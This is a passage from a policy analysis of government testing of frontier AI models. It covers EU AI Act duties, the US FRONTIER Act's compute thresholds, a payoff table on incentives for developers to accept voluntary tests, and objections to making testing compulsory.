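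The EU has a much larger market and already has compulsory rules. Article 55 of its AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Developers must evaluate these models and attack them to find weaknesses, but may do so themselves. Signatories to the code of practice, which Meta refused to sign, also agree to have independent outsiders evaluate the models, unless a model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through a full assessment or the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluator.

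The AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself, demand access to it, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. A developer that sells in the EU therefore cannot flatly refuse a government tester, although it may not face one until after release. The Act applies to models that developers place on the EU market, so it mostly leaves out internal use. Unlike the American framework of August 2026, it covers the largest open-weight models, including Chinese ones.

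### Changing the incentives without compulsion

Governments could also keep testing voluntary but make declining less attractive by publishing the names of decliners, giving contracts only to developers that take the test, or protecting participants from some lawsuits. The table applies these measures to four developers, three of them from earlier examples.

The confident developer sees a 2 percent chance of danger and would lose 100 in a disaster. The indifferent developer sees a 10 percent chance and would lose 20. The other two would release the model regardless of the test result, and they gain 10 if it passes and lose 30 if it fails. One puts the chance of danger at 20 percent and the other at 50 percent. The test costs 5, so a developer takes it only if the figure in the table is above 5.

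| Measure | Confident | Indifferent | Hiding a possible danger | Hiding a likely danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 | −10 |
| A public list that costs each decliner 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | −6 |
| A contract worth 20 for taking the test | 22 | 22 | 22 | 10 |
| A contract worth 20 for passing the test | 21.6 | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| Protection from up to 40 in lawsuits after a disaster | 2.8 | 4 | 10 | 10 |

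A public list would bring in every developer except the one with the most to hide. It would remove the excuse in Dye's model, because a developer that refused a test could no longer pass as one that was never asked. The list should record which models the government asked for, which it received and when. It should also record whether another government had asked the developer to refuse. Otherwise, a list in September would have named Anthropic without giving the most likely reason for its refusal. The FRONTIER Act's public registry would list the developers that had filed documents, which is less informative.

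The table assumes that customers punish a developer for appearing on the list. The experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin suggests that many people would not draw the right conclusion from a company's silence, but they may react more strongly to an official statement that it refused a test. Britain could publish such a list without a new law. Its testers have avoided doing so to preserve their relationships with the companies, which is a serious concern while the companies can still withdraw.

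A contract can attract even a developer that is hiding a likely danger, if the government rewards developers for taking the test rather than for passing it. Like the early Responsible Care program, such a scheme would attract poor performers, so officials must not present the contract as proof of safety. Contracts have no effect on developers that sell nothing to the government, which probably include the Chinese companies.

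Legal protection appeals most to developers that expect to need it. It appeals less to confident developers, which see little chance of a lawsuit, and to indifferent ones, which have little to lose in court. The protection should apply only if the developer fixes the problems testers find. Otherwise a company could take the test, ignore the result and leave victims to bear the losses.

A bill that Schiff and others introduced in July 2026 would offer a different sort of protection by letting companies share information and agree to delay or limit high-risk models if they first give written notice. The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) compares it with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about hacking threats. The bill would influence confident developers more than indifferent ones, since a rival's warning can change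 a confident developer's decision.

None of these incentives would prevent a repeat of the White House's September request. Only an understanding between governments can do that. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is still unclear whether the unpublished American framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Objections to compulsory testing

Governments may not have enough testers. The 15 closed American releases between May and November 2026 amount to about 26 a year. UK AISI, the better funded of the two testing bodies, has managed about 15 tests a year, many of them after release. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the July bill creates the office responsible for nearly all its rules in one line of its definitions. The testing methods are also immature. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026),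 commenting on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, warned that the blueprint's evaluations, audits and conditions on government purchasing rely on methods that do not yet exist.

Supporters of private verifiers reply that licensing adds testers faster than the government can hire them. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, also prefers licensed verifiers to technical standards written into law, because verifiers can change their methods as AI changes. Licensing answers the objection about outdated rules better than the one about capacity, since verifiers would recruit from the same small group of experts as the government. A government short of staff could instead require full tests only for models that are clearly more capable than earlier ones. It would then need a reliable quick test to identify those models, and hacking tests run on small computing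 budgets have given misleading scores.

Mandatory testing still helps when the tests are poor, but it helps less. In the six-developer example, the chance of a harmful release was 0.645 when the most optimistic developer declined. If all six must take the test and obey the result, but the testers share a blind spot that makes them miss the danger half the time, the chance falls to about 0.32.

Developers also object to delay, as Zuckerberg did when he called a 30- or 60-day review a meaningful one. Delay hurts a developer partly because rivals that skip the test gain ground. If that lost ground accounts for 3 of the test's cost of 5, a rule that applies to everyone reduces the cost to 2. Foreign developers that face no review could still gain ground. But the best open-weight Chinese models trail the best closed models in hacking ability by about four to eight months, so a 30-day review would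 use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. A review lasting several months would be much harder to defend.

Critics fear that regulation will protect the companies that are already ahead. In November 2026 the signers of a public statement accused Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", according to Hashim and colleagues. Anthropic does have an interest in its draft bill. The company lost nearly three weeks of sales to a government halt, and the bill would limit the government's power to halt models. The charge applies less to the FRONTIER Act, whose heaviest duties fall on about five of the largest companies. The risk is greater with MONITOR's licenses because waiting for approval is harder for a small developer.

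Large companies would gain little by moving abroad. The FRONTIER Act applies to any developer operating in interstate or foreign commerce, so it would still cover a company that moved its headquarters but kept its American customers. A developer could instead leave a market. Meta kept its multimodal Llama models out of the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation, though that dispute was mainly about data protection. The bill might also cover Chinese developers, but the government would struggle to collect fines from a company with no American assets, and Americans could still download its published weights.

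Staying under a threshold is easier. The July text closes one loophole by counting the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for training (U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026)). But a company with no revenue could spend billions on a powerful model and only have to submit reports, because a company must meet both revenue and spending thresholds to fall into either upper tier.

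The larger problem is that the July summary gives the regulator power to raise the thresholds but mentions none to lower them. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, an ability that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 0.75 × 10²⁶ in two years, which is below the threshold. Developers could then build models as dangerous as those the law was written to cover without having to file even a report. A rule based on tested ability as well as computing would avoid this, but applying it would require testing models below the computing threshold.
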